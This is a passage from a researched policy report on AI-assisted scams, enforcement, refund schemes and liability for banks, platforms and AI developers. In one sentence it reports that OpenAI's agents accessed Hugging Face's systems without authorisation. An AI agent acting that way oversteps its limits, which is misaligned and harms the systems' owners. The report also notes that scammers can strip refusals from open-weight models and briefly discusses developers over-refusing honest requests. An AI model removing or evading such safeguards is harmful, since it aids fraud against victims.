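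The result is a ratio of arrests to incidents, which can differ greatly from the share of perpetrators caught. Suppose 1,000 scammers each cheat 200 people in a year, and police arrest 100 of the scammers. The ratio is one arrest for every 2,000 incidents, or 0.05%, even though police caught 10% of the scammers.

The ratio also compares different crimes, since most of the arrests were for hacking while the complaints included every kind of internet fraud. A romance scammer arrested for wire fraud might not be counted among the arrests, even though the victims' complaints would be counted. This makes the estimate too low for fraud. On the other hand, not every arrest leads to a conviction, and Eoyang and colleagues note that the FBI reported only nine convictions in 2016 from cases it had developed with its complaint data.

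People who repeated the number gradually changed its meaning. *Fighting cybercrime* (Dixon, 2019), a World Economic Forum article, gave it as the chance of being "successfully investigated and prosecuted" and compared it with 46% for violent crime. But the 46% covers only reported crimes, so the fairer comparison is with 0.3%. The 46% also measures the share of cases that police solve, and one arrested scammer could account for hundreds of cases.

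A year later, the Forum used the 0.05% figure as the chance of bringing organised cybercrime groups to justice in the United States, according to Dark Reading's *The Cybercrime Pandemic Keeps Spreading*. Gressel and colleagues then applied it to romance-baiting scammers worldwide. Third Way never calculated a global rate, and Lawfare reports that it found no dataset that would allow one. Third Way's later *A Roadmap to Strengthen US Cyber Enforcement* states that three in 1,000 incidents reported to the FBI lead to an arrest. That figure is also a little too definite, because nobody matched the arrests to the complaints.

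So the share of scammers caught is unknown. It is probably well above 0.05% for people running scams from an apartment in Ohio, but it could be below that for the bosses of compounds in Myanmar.

### Why scammers are hard to catch

Many scammers live in a different country from their victims. Police then have to ask a foreign government for records, an arrest and perhaps extradition, and each request can fail. The delay alone can ruin a case. TechTarget, citing a 2026 assessment by the European police agency Europol, reports that many countries don't require companies to retain data, so evidence can disappear before investigators reach it. Criminal markets have also moved from dark-web forums to encrypted messaging platforms.

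Gressel and colleagues found that managers of scam compounds paid local authorities for protection, which makes the nearest police force the least likely to act against them.

When police do act, they often arrest the workers rather than the leaders. INTERPOL says that authorities regularly shut down scam centres, but that the leaders remain hard to identify because they hide behind intermediaries and shell companies. The workers are easy to find, and many of them are trafficking victims. Arresting them improves police statistics but gives their bosses little reason to stop.

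AI use may make some scammers easier to investigate, because it can leave detailed records of their business with the AI company. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published by the American company OpenAI, describes a scam network in Cambodia whose members hid their names from victims but had ChatGPT analyse the network's accounts. ChatGPT also wrote daily reports for them that listed each victim, the staff responsible and how much to take in the final payment. Some users who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". The report mentions banned accounts but no arrests.

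### Whether harsher sentences would deter

Expected punishment is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. The table shows the expected number of days in prison for each year of scamming.

| Chance of punishment per year | 5-year sentence | 10-year sentence | 20-year sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 18 | 37 | 73 |
| 10% | 183 | 365 | 730 |

The first row uses 0.05% as a scammer's own yearly risk, as Gressel and colleagues' wording suggests. The last row gives the risk in the example with 1,000 scammers, where police also make one arrest for every 2,000 incidents. Misreading the statistic can therefore make expected punishment look 200 times smaller than it is.

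Doubling the sentence has the same effect in the table as doubling the chance of punishment. In reality, a longer sentence probably deters less, because the extra years are far in the future and people who don't expect to be caught may never think about them. HuffPost's *Cybersecurity, Cybercrime and Our Government*, an older opinion piece, argues that no punishment can deter if the risk of being caught is nearly zero. This slightly exaggerates, but in the first row, raising the sentence from five years to 20 adds less than three days to the expected sentence.

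The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would set separate penalties for fraud committed with the help of AI. Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced it on 25 November 2025, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. Lieu had proposed an earlier version the year before, according to MeriTalk's *House Bill Would Boost Penalties for AI-Driven Fraud*. PolicyRisk's tracker page, *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, lists the current bill as introduced, the first step in the legislative process. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

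The bill is milder than its publicity suggests. Its maximum prison terms for AI-assisted fraud are 20 years for mail or wire fraud and 30 years for bank fraud, which are already the limits for the same crimes without AI. Its prison terms for money laundering and for impersonating federal officials also match the existing limits. Yet Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), a news summary on the sponsor's website, says the bill would raise maximum prison terms as well as fines.

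The bill would raise the maximum fine for wire fraud involving AI to $1 million. An individual convicted of ordinary wire fraud can usually be fined up to $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. For someone with a 10% yearly risk of conviction, the extra $750,000 adds at most $75,000 to the expected yearly fine, which might matter to a small-time fraudster in the United States. If the risk is 0.05%, it adds at most $375, and a scammer who gains more than that from using AI in a year would keep using it. Many scammers also could not pay a $1 million fine.

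The wording is also so broad that a fraud assisted by AI could include one in which a worker asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar. If most scammers already use AI in that way, the higher fine would apply to nearly all of them and do little to single out the most harmful uses.

Governments could do more to make punishment more likely. The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* notes that the United States has no central system for reporting fraud and no centre for combining the data. A March 2026 executive order required several departments to prepare a plan against cybercrime by July. In the same month Britain announced more than £250 million over three years for its fraud strategy, which includes a centre where police, banks, telephone companies and technology platforms are meant to work together.

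### Refusals and bans by AI providers

AI providers can act against scammers without identifying them or going to court. They can train a model to refuse a request, and they can close the account that made it.

In February 2026 OpenAI described a network it called "Date Bait", which very likely operated from Cambodia. The network advertised a fake dating agency, Klub Romantis, to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman the target wanted and sent him to Telegram. There, people using ChatGPT and automated software persuaded him to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers asked one victim for 20.5 million rupiah (about $1,200, although OpenAI gives the figure as $12,000 in a caption) to fix an invented data error.

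OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. It estimated that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested that they made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and workers may exaggerate their results to supervisors.

A second network, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to scams. Its members posed as lawyers from at least six fake firms, offered to recover the losses and asked for fees in advance. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking it for a reply in the style of a lawyer. They also used OpenAI's models to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association.

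The card shows a weakness of refusals, since a model should have had good reason to decline that request. Most of the other requests contained much less evidence of fraud. Honest lawyers also ask for translations into American English, and a model that refused every request a scammer might make would be useless to everyone else.

A refusal may also come too late to stop an operation. The clearest example in OpenAI's report concerns political influence rather than fraud. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

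In August 2026, OpenAI closed accounts connected to scams in the Cambodian city of Poipet and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Without a block on registrations, a banned user can open another account. But workers in scam compounds already use VPNs, so they could easily get around a block based on location.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, including scams and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the company banned the accounts in every case. In all but one case, which did not involve fraud, the users worked with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its more powerful Fable and Mythos classes.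 Scammers may not need the most powerful models, since they mostly ask for translation and friendly conversation. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) reported a romance-scam bot that ran on AI models.

These reports are good evidence that providers find some scammers, but they don't show what share, because a provider can only describe the cases it detected. Bans at most interrupted the compounds where workers used ChatGPT every day.

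A ban by an AI provider probably disrupts an automated scam more than one with human staff. If the scam's chatbot depends on a single API account, closing that account ends all its conversations at once. Workers who copy and paste a chatbot's replies can switch to another account or chatbot within minutes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that malicious users increasingly seemed to work with several models, which makes a ban by any one provider less effective. Bans may therefore give scammers a modest reason to keep people involved.

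### Models that nobody can switch off

That reason doesn't apply if the scammer runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own computer. There is no account to close, and no provider sees the messages. The scammer can also remove the model's tendency to refuse.

Open-weight models are already good enough for phishing, as the Braunschweig experiment showed. Keeping up an affectionate conversation for weeks requires a more capable model, but the best open-weight models are now stronger than the commercial model that won people's trust in Gressel and colleagues' experiment.

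Many of these models are Chinese, and scam bosses had told their workers to avoid Chinese AI for fear of government surveillance. That fear is sensible for a chatbot on a Chinese company's servers, but less so for a downloaded model, which can run without sending anything to its developer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that Chinese influence campaigns favour locally run Chinese models, so other groups that want to avoid American providers already use this method.

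Large scam companies can afford the hardware and technical skill needed to run their own model. If they still prefer ChatGPT, the most likely explanation is that it is convenient and bans have not been frequent enough to make them leave.

### Money and raids

A scammer who writes perfect messages still has to receive the money and keep it. Countries can use INTERPOL's I-GRIP system to ask each other to stop a suspicious payment. Stopping the payment keeps the money from the scammer even if police never identify them.

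International police work against fraud is small in scale so far. INTERPOL says it has supported more than 1,500 international fraud cases since 2024, involving $1.1 billion in lost assets. It estimates global fraud losses for 2025 alone at $442 billion, a figure the Wilson Center cites. Even if police had recovered every dollar in those cases, the total would have been about 0.25% of one year's losses. The loss estimate is very uncertain, and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance puts the annual total at more than twice as much.

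In March 2026 INTERPOL announced Operation Shadow Storm, a task force funded by the British Home Office. It is meant to freeze accounts, cut off communications and coordinate raids on scam compounds. Combining these measures makes sense because many scam companies that lost only their building have reopened in villas. Losing their accounts as well would force them to rebuild their laundering networks, which takes longer than finding new premises.

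### How enforcement affects the choice to automate

Raids, frozen accounts and prison make fraud less attractive, but a scammer faces them whether people or software write the messages, so they don't affect the choice between the two. A business's liability does affect that choice if a chatbot makes more costly errors than the people it replaces.

Scammers therefore face some constraints, but it is roughly true that they have "no such constraint" on replacing people with AI, at least until the final stage. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would be unusual in penalising the use of AI itself, but at realistic risks of conviction the extra fine is too small to make many scammers keep their staff.

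Raids may even encourage automation, as Gressel and colleagues expect. If a government raided more compounds without also going after the money, it could free many trafficked workers but also give their bosses a stronger reason to replace them with software.

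## Moving liability to banks, platforms and AI developers

A victim who can't find the scammer may still be able to recover the money from an intermediary, a lawful business that the scam passed through. The argument for this comes from the economics of accident law, where the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent them at the lowest cost, even if somebody else is more to blame.

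Suppose a bank's customers lose £1 million a year to scams, and a fraud check costing £300,000 a year would prevent £400,000 of those losses. If customers bear their own losses, the bank saves nothing by paying for the check. If the bank has to refund them in full, the check leaves it £100,000 better off. But if the bank pays only half of each refund, the check saves it £200,000, which is less than the check costs. How a scheme divides the loss can therefore matter as much as whether it makes banks pay.

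Making intermediaries liable also avoids the need to prove that a scammer used AI, which special penalties for AI fraud would require. A bank that owes a refund owes it whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

### The British refund scheme

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment companies have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the scammer tricks someone into sending the money themselves. Many large banks had already joined a voluntary code. Its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while companies outside it refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

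Suppose a customer of Bank A sends £10,000 to a fake builder whose account is at Bank B. When the customer reports the scam, Bank A checks that the scheme covers the payment and that the customer took enough care. It normally has five business days to pay the refund, and may deduct up to £100. If it deducts the full £100, the customer receives £9,900, and Bank B owes Bank A half of that, or £4,950.

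The banks can reduce their loss by recovering money before the scammer moves it. Sending banks have recovered about 16% of the value of claims that qualify for a refund. At that rate, they would recover £1,600 of the £10,000, leaving the two banks with a loss of £8,300.

The result changes with the circumstances.

| What happened to the £10,000 | Minimum refund | Each bank's share |
|---|---|---|
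| Ordinary case, with the full £100 deduction | £9,900 | £4,950 |
| The customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| The customer did not take enough care | £0 | £0 |
| The money went to an account abroad | £0 | £0 |
| The money went to a cryptocurrency exchange | £0 | £0 |

Taking enough care includes paying attention to the bank's warnings, reporting the scam promptly and answering the bank's questions. The regulator's rules let a bank refuse a refund only if the customer was grossly negligent, which is much worse than being careless. Refunds are also capped at £85,000 per claim, but more than 99% of eligible claims are below that.

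The exclusion for cryptocurrency matters much more. Victims of romance-baiting scams often buy cryptocurrency through an exchange and then send it to a fake investment site. The scheme covers neither the payment to the exchange nor the cryptocurrency transfer, so many of these victims have no right to a refund.

### Whether British losses fell or moved

Frontier Economics estimates that APP scam losses over Faster Payments, the system that carries most British bank transfers, were 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023. That is a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000. (A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) gives a reduction of about 35,000 cases, which seems to confuse the new monthly level with the size of the fall.)

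Every bank came under the rules at the same time, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and looked instead at which companies improved most. Losses fell furthest at those with the highest fraud rates in 2023, which also had the most room to improve. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies tend to do better after an unusually bad year anyway.

The interviews are more persuasive. One company outside the voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then introduced new machine-learning models, closer monitoring of incoming payments and a way to hold risky transfers. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

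Banks that already refunded their customers described smaller changes. The clearest was for incoming payments, because the receiving bank had rarely paid anything before. Receiving banks now have a reason to look for money mules, which is sensible because a shortage of mules can hold a scammer back. For outgoing payments, however, a bank that used to pay the whole refund now pays only half, which could weaken its incentive to stop scam payments.

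Some fraud may have moved to international payments, which the scheme excludes. Losses to APP scams involving these payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, more than half the amount by which losses inside the main domestic system fell. Frontier Economics could not establish how much of this rise the scheme caused. The international figures count claims by the date banks closed them, so some of the scams may have happened before the scheme began.

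This uncertainty determines whether the scheme has paid for itself.

| Annual effect | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in observed losses | +£73 million |
| Extra costs for banks, apart from refunds | −£44 million to −£56 million |
| Net benefit from these two | +£17 million to +£29 million |
| Likely fall in losses that victims had not yet reported | +£18 million |
| Rise in international scams, if the scheme caused all of it | −£39 million |
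| Net benefit with everything included | −£4 million to +£8 million |

Frontier Economics thinks the true net benefit is probably positive, because AI and the growth of online payments would otherwise have increased fraud. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much fraud would have grown.

The data is also least informative about investment scams, which victims can take around 18 months on average to report. Most from the scheme's first year had probably not been reported when Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, so the evaluation can't show whether the scheme reduced them.

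The share of APP losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The regulator, the PSR (2026), gives a higher figure of 88%, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026, mainly because it leaves out payments that the scheme doesn't cover. For someone who has lost money through a cryptocurrency exchange, 65% is the better guide, although rates at individual companies ranged from 21% to 94%.

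The scheme is still changing. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, partly because outcomes for victims remain inconsistent.

### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, makes a business pay only if it breached a specific duty. It covers phishing in which a victim enters login details on a fake site, which a scammer then uses to take money. Banks must, for example, alert customers to outgoing payments and give them a way to freeze their accounts at any hour. Telephone companies must filter out text messages with known malicious links.

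If the bank failed in one of its duties, it bears the whole loss. If the bank complied but the telephone company didn't, the telephone company pays. If both complied, the customer gets nothing under the framework, even when a well-written phishing message got past both companies. This gives a business a strong reason to meet its listed duties, but little reason to do more. The framework also excludes payments that victims make themselves, so it doesn't cover romance-baiting.

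Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, is broader. It can require banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. The duties apply to an industry only once the government designates it, and detailed codes then set out what companies must do. Victims don't get an automatic refund and have to show that a business failed in its duties, although an ombudsman can decide the complaint and divide compensation among several businesses. A romance-baiting victim could in principle claim against the dating app as well as the bank.

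The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is close to becoming law. Governments adopted it by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, according to the software vendor Finologee. That would be late 2028 at the earliest.

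Under the main refund rule, banks will have 15 business days to refund customers scammed by someone posing as their bank. TechRepublic's *EU Reaches Landmark Deal to Curb Online Payment Fraud* reports that the refund covers the full loss if the victim tells both the police and the payment provider. Victims of other scams have more limited rights to a refund. For instance, banks must check that the name on a transfer matches the account, and are liable for fraud losses that result if the check fails. This won't help a romance-baiting victim who knowingly sends money to the named account.

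| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Who pays | Romance-baiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | In force since October 2024 | Both banks, half each | Covered for transfers to a scammer's UK account, but not for payments to cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Singapore | In force since December 2024 | The bank or telephone company that failed in a duty | Not covered |
| Australia | Passed in February 2025, with duties starting industry by industry | Any designated business that failed in its duties | Covered in principle |
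| EU | Final vote due on 14 December 2026 | The bank, which can sometimes recover the money from a platform | Outside the main refund rule |

### Platforms that carry scam content

Banks see a scam only when the money moves, but a social media company may have shown the victim the advertisement that started it. Some people Frontier Economics consulted argued that the British scheme puts too little pressure on platforms and telephone companies, where much of the fraud begins. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use.

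The EU regulation addresses part of this. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* explains that a platform will have to repay a bank that has refunded a victim if the platform was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation* reports that the technology industry group CCIA Europe called this approach "dangerous and misguided" and said it would make life easier for fraudsters. A bank might be less careful if it expected a platform to cover its refunds, but it can't count on that because it recovers nothing unless the platform failed to act on a warning.

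The greater weakness is that liability begins only after someone reports the content. A scammer can use an image generator and a language model to replace a deleted advertisement with a slightly different one in minutes, and the platform may be able to argue that nobody had reported the new version. The rule also does little about private messages, which only the victim is likely to report.

American platforms currently have a financial reason to accept some scam advertising. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), testimony to the US Senate Committee on Aging in July 2026, cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate on Medicare scams. Ads from the 30 largest scam advertisers appeared on Facebook 215 million times in a year and earned Meta, its owner, an estimated $14.3 million. The testimony also cites Reuters' finding that Meta sometimes charged likely scammers more instead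 of blocking them.

Winters, who works for the Consumer Federation of America, also claimed that known scam advertisements bring in 10% of Meta's $160 billion annual revenue. That overstates what Reuters found. The 10% was Meta's internal projection and included advertisements for banned goods. The federation is suing Meta over scam advertisements, so it has a stake in the argument. But even a much smaller share would be a lot of money, and a platform that earns it without paying for victims' losses has a weak incentive to investigate.

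The SCAM Act, a bill by Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent fraudulent advertisements. Gallego's office says it would also strengthen enforcement by the FTC and the states. The bill, whose full title is the *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), was introduced on 4 February and referred to a committee. Like the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends.

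### Objections to charging intermediaries

People might take less care if they know that a bank will refund them. So far, the PSR has found no indication that people in Britain have become significantly less cautious. But only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme, so this finding may not hold if it becomes widely known. Even then, people would still have reasons to be careful, since a victim faces distress, a possible £100 deduction and the risk that the bank will refuse the refund.

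Banks may also block honest payments. After the scheme began, fraud made up about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments. Suppose a filter stops half of that fraud and wrongly holds 0.1% of honest payments. For every £1 million sent, it stops £58 of fraud and holds about £1,000 of honest payments, or about £17 for each pound of fraud stopped. A short delay may be worth it, but a family could lose a house purchase if the bank holds the payment for too long. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had made some payments harder, but found limited evidence of serious harm.

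The remaining objection is that customers will pay through higher fees. In Britain, the total cost of refunds did not change, because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller amount. Their other costs rose by £44 million to £56 million a year. Passing on the whole increase would cost each British adult about £1 a year. This seems a reasonable price for spreading losses that can ruin an individual, although the cost is harder on small payment companies than on large banks. A&O Shearman reports that the regulator has seen no evidence of companies leaving the market.

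### Whether a developer is liable for a user's fraud now

Suing an AI developer is harder for a victim than claiming a refund from a bank. A company that deploys a customer-service chatbot may be liable for what the chatbot tells customers, but a developer whose model translated a scammer's messages did not choose the lie or deal with the victim.

A developer might be liable for aiding a fraud, but generally only if it knew about the fraud and gave substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies did not aid a terrorist attack merely by letting the group behind it use services that were open to everyone. That case concerned a terrorism statute, but a developer could make much the same argument about an ordinary chatbot account. The argument would be much weaker if the developer had read messages that openly described the scam and left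 the account running.

The victim could instead claim that the developer was negligent. A court would have to accept that a developer owes a duty of care to strangers whom its users defraud, and that the scammer's crime doesn't break the link between the developer's carelessness and the loss. Both are hard to establish. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, would not help much, because the developer would blame the user.

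Regulators can also act against AI developers, but the FTC has narrowed that option. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews, on the theory that the company had given others the means to deceive. In December 2025 the FTC set that order aside. Winters cites the reversal as an example of the government refusing to hold technology companies accountable. The FTC can still act against a company's own deception, and states have their own consumer laws, but a developer now has less reason to fear a federal case over what its users write.

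### Proposals in Congress

At the end of September 2026, senators from both parties called for AI companies to face civil and criminal liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes the proposed liability as covering both makers and users of advanced models, for "the misuse of these systems". That could easily include fraud, but the hearing was about hacking by AI agents. Liu (2026) explains in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that in July OpenAI's agents accessed the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation.

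Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired the hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that his bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal hacking laws apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. Roll Call described the bill as planned, but by that evening *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it.

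Hawley summarised the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". The principle suits an agent that breaks into a computer without being asked. It is less useful for fraud, where the model usually does what the user asks and the user causes the harm. Unless the bill's scope is expanded, it would probably not help scam victims.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that the FTC's powers and state tort law could already support some civil cases. Ohm warned that criminal law may be less useful because it often requires proof of intent. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Most of the Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China, though one of them, Ashley Moody, raised AI-powered fraud.

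Two other proposals come closer to helping scam victims. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when one causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. A victim would still struggle to show that a model was defective for translating a message correctly. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Scam victims are third parties because they have no agreement with the developer, but the draft is mainly about harm that AI agents cause.

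None of these had become law by early December. Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that company liability is among the party's priorities.

### The case for and against charging developers

Developers can see signs of fraud that victims and banks can't. The Cambodian scammers who had ChatGPT write daily reports on each victim gave OpenAI much clearer evidence than any one victim had. A developer can also close an account in seconds, wherever its owner is. The Institute for Law & AI argues that liability does little to deter people who already know they are breaking the law, while developers have the most control over whether such people get access to powerful systems.

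In the Senate testimony, Winters describes a "scam stack" in which data brokers, AI tools, advertising systems and payment companies each contribute to a scam. On this view, every company involved should be accountable. Winters also cites a Boston Consulting Group forecast that AI will cut the cost of running a scam by at least 90% over the next few years. If developers earn money from the tools that cause this drop, it seems fair to ask them to pay for some of the damage.

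But most of a scammer's requests to an AI model look harmless, which is why safety filters missed the romance-baiting conversations. A developer that had to pay for every fraud it failed to recognise might refuse requests from many honest people.

Strict liability could be a poor fit for AI developers. Suppose one chatbot conversation in a million contributes to a scam that costs someone $50,000. Full liability would add five cents to the average cost of a conversation, more than three times the 1.5 cents that Squire spent on text for each simulated furniture sale. The developer could raise prices for everyone or stop offering translation to people it can't identify. Neither would be a good result if a bank could have prevented the same loss by holding one payment.

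Scammers could also download an open-weight model instead. Liability might discourage developers from releasing strong open-weight models, which would greatly disadvantage honest users, and it would not stop scammers from using models already released.

Scammers can't replace a bank account as easily as an AI model, which they can download. Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet, but most victims still have to buy the currency with money from a bank. General liability therefore suits payment companies better than AI developers. This also suggests that Britain's exclusion of cryptocurrency exchanges leaves open the route that large scam companies most need.

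The case for holding developers liable is stronger when a precaution is cheap and honest users would barely notice it, as with voice cloning. Winters cites a 2025 Consumer Reports assessment that found most of the major voice-cloning services it examined lacked basic safeguards, such as checking that the person whose voice is being cloned has consented. Few honest customers need to clone a stranger's voice without permission, so a company that skips this check has little excuse when someone uses a cloned voice to impersonate a victim's grandchild.

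A narrower rule for chatbots would make a developer liable if it ignored clear evidence of fraud, such as a bank's report that named an account or messages that openly discussed stealing from victims. The rule would have to require developers to look for such evidence, or they would have a reason not to check. It would also need to protect users' privacy, since looking for fraud means reading or scanning conversations that are mostly innocent. Even a well-designed rule would miss a careful scammer who asks only for translations, but it would cover accounts like those of the ChatGPT users who gave their occupation as "scammer".
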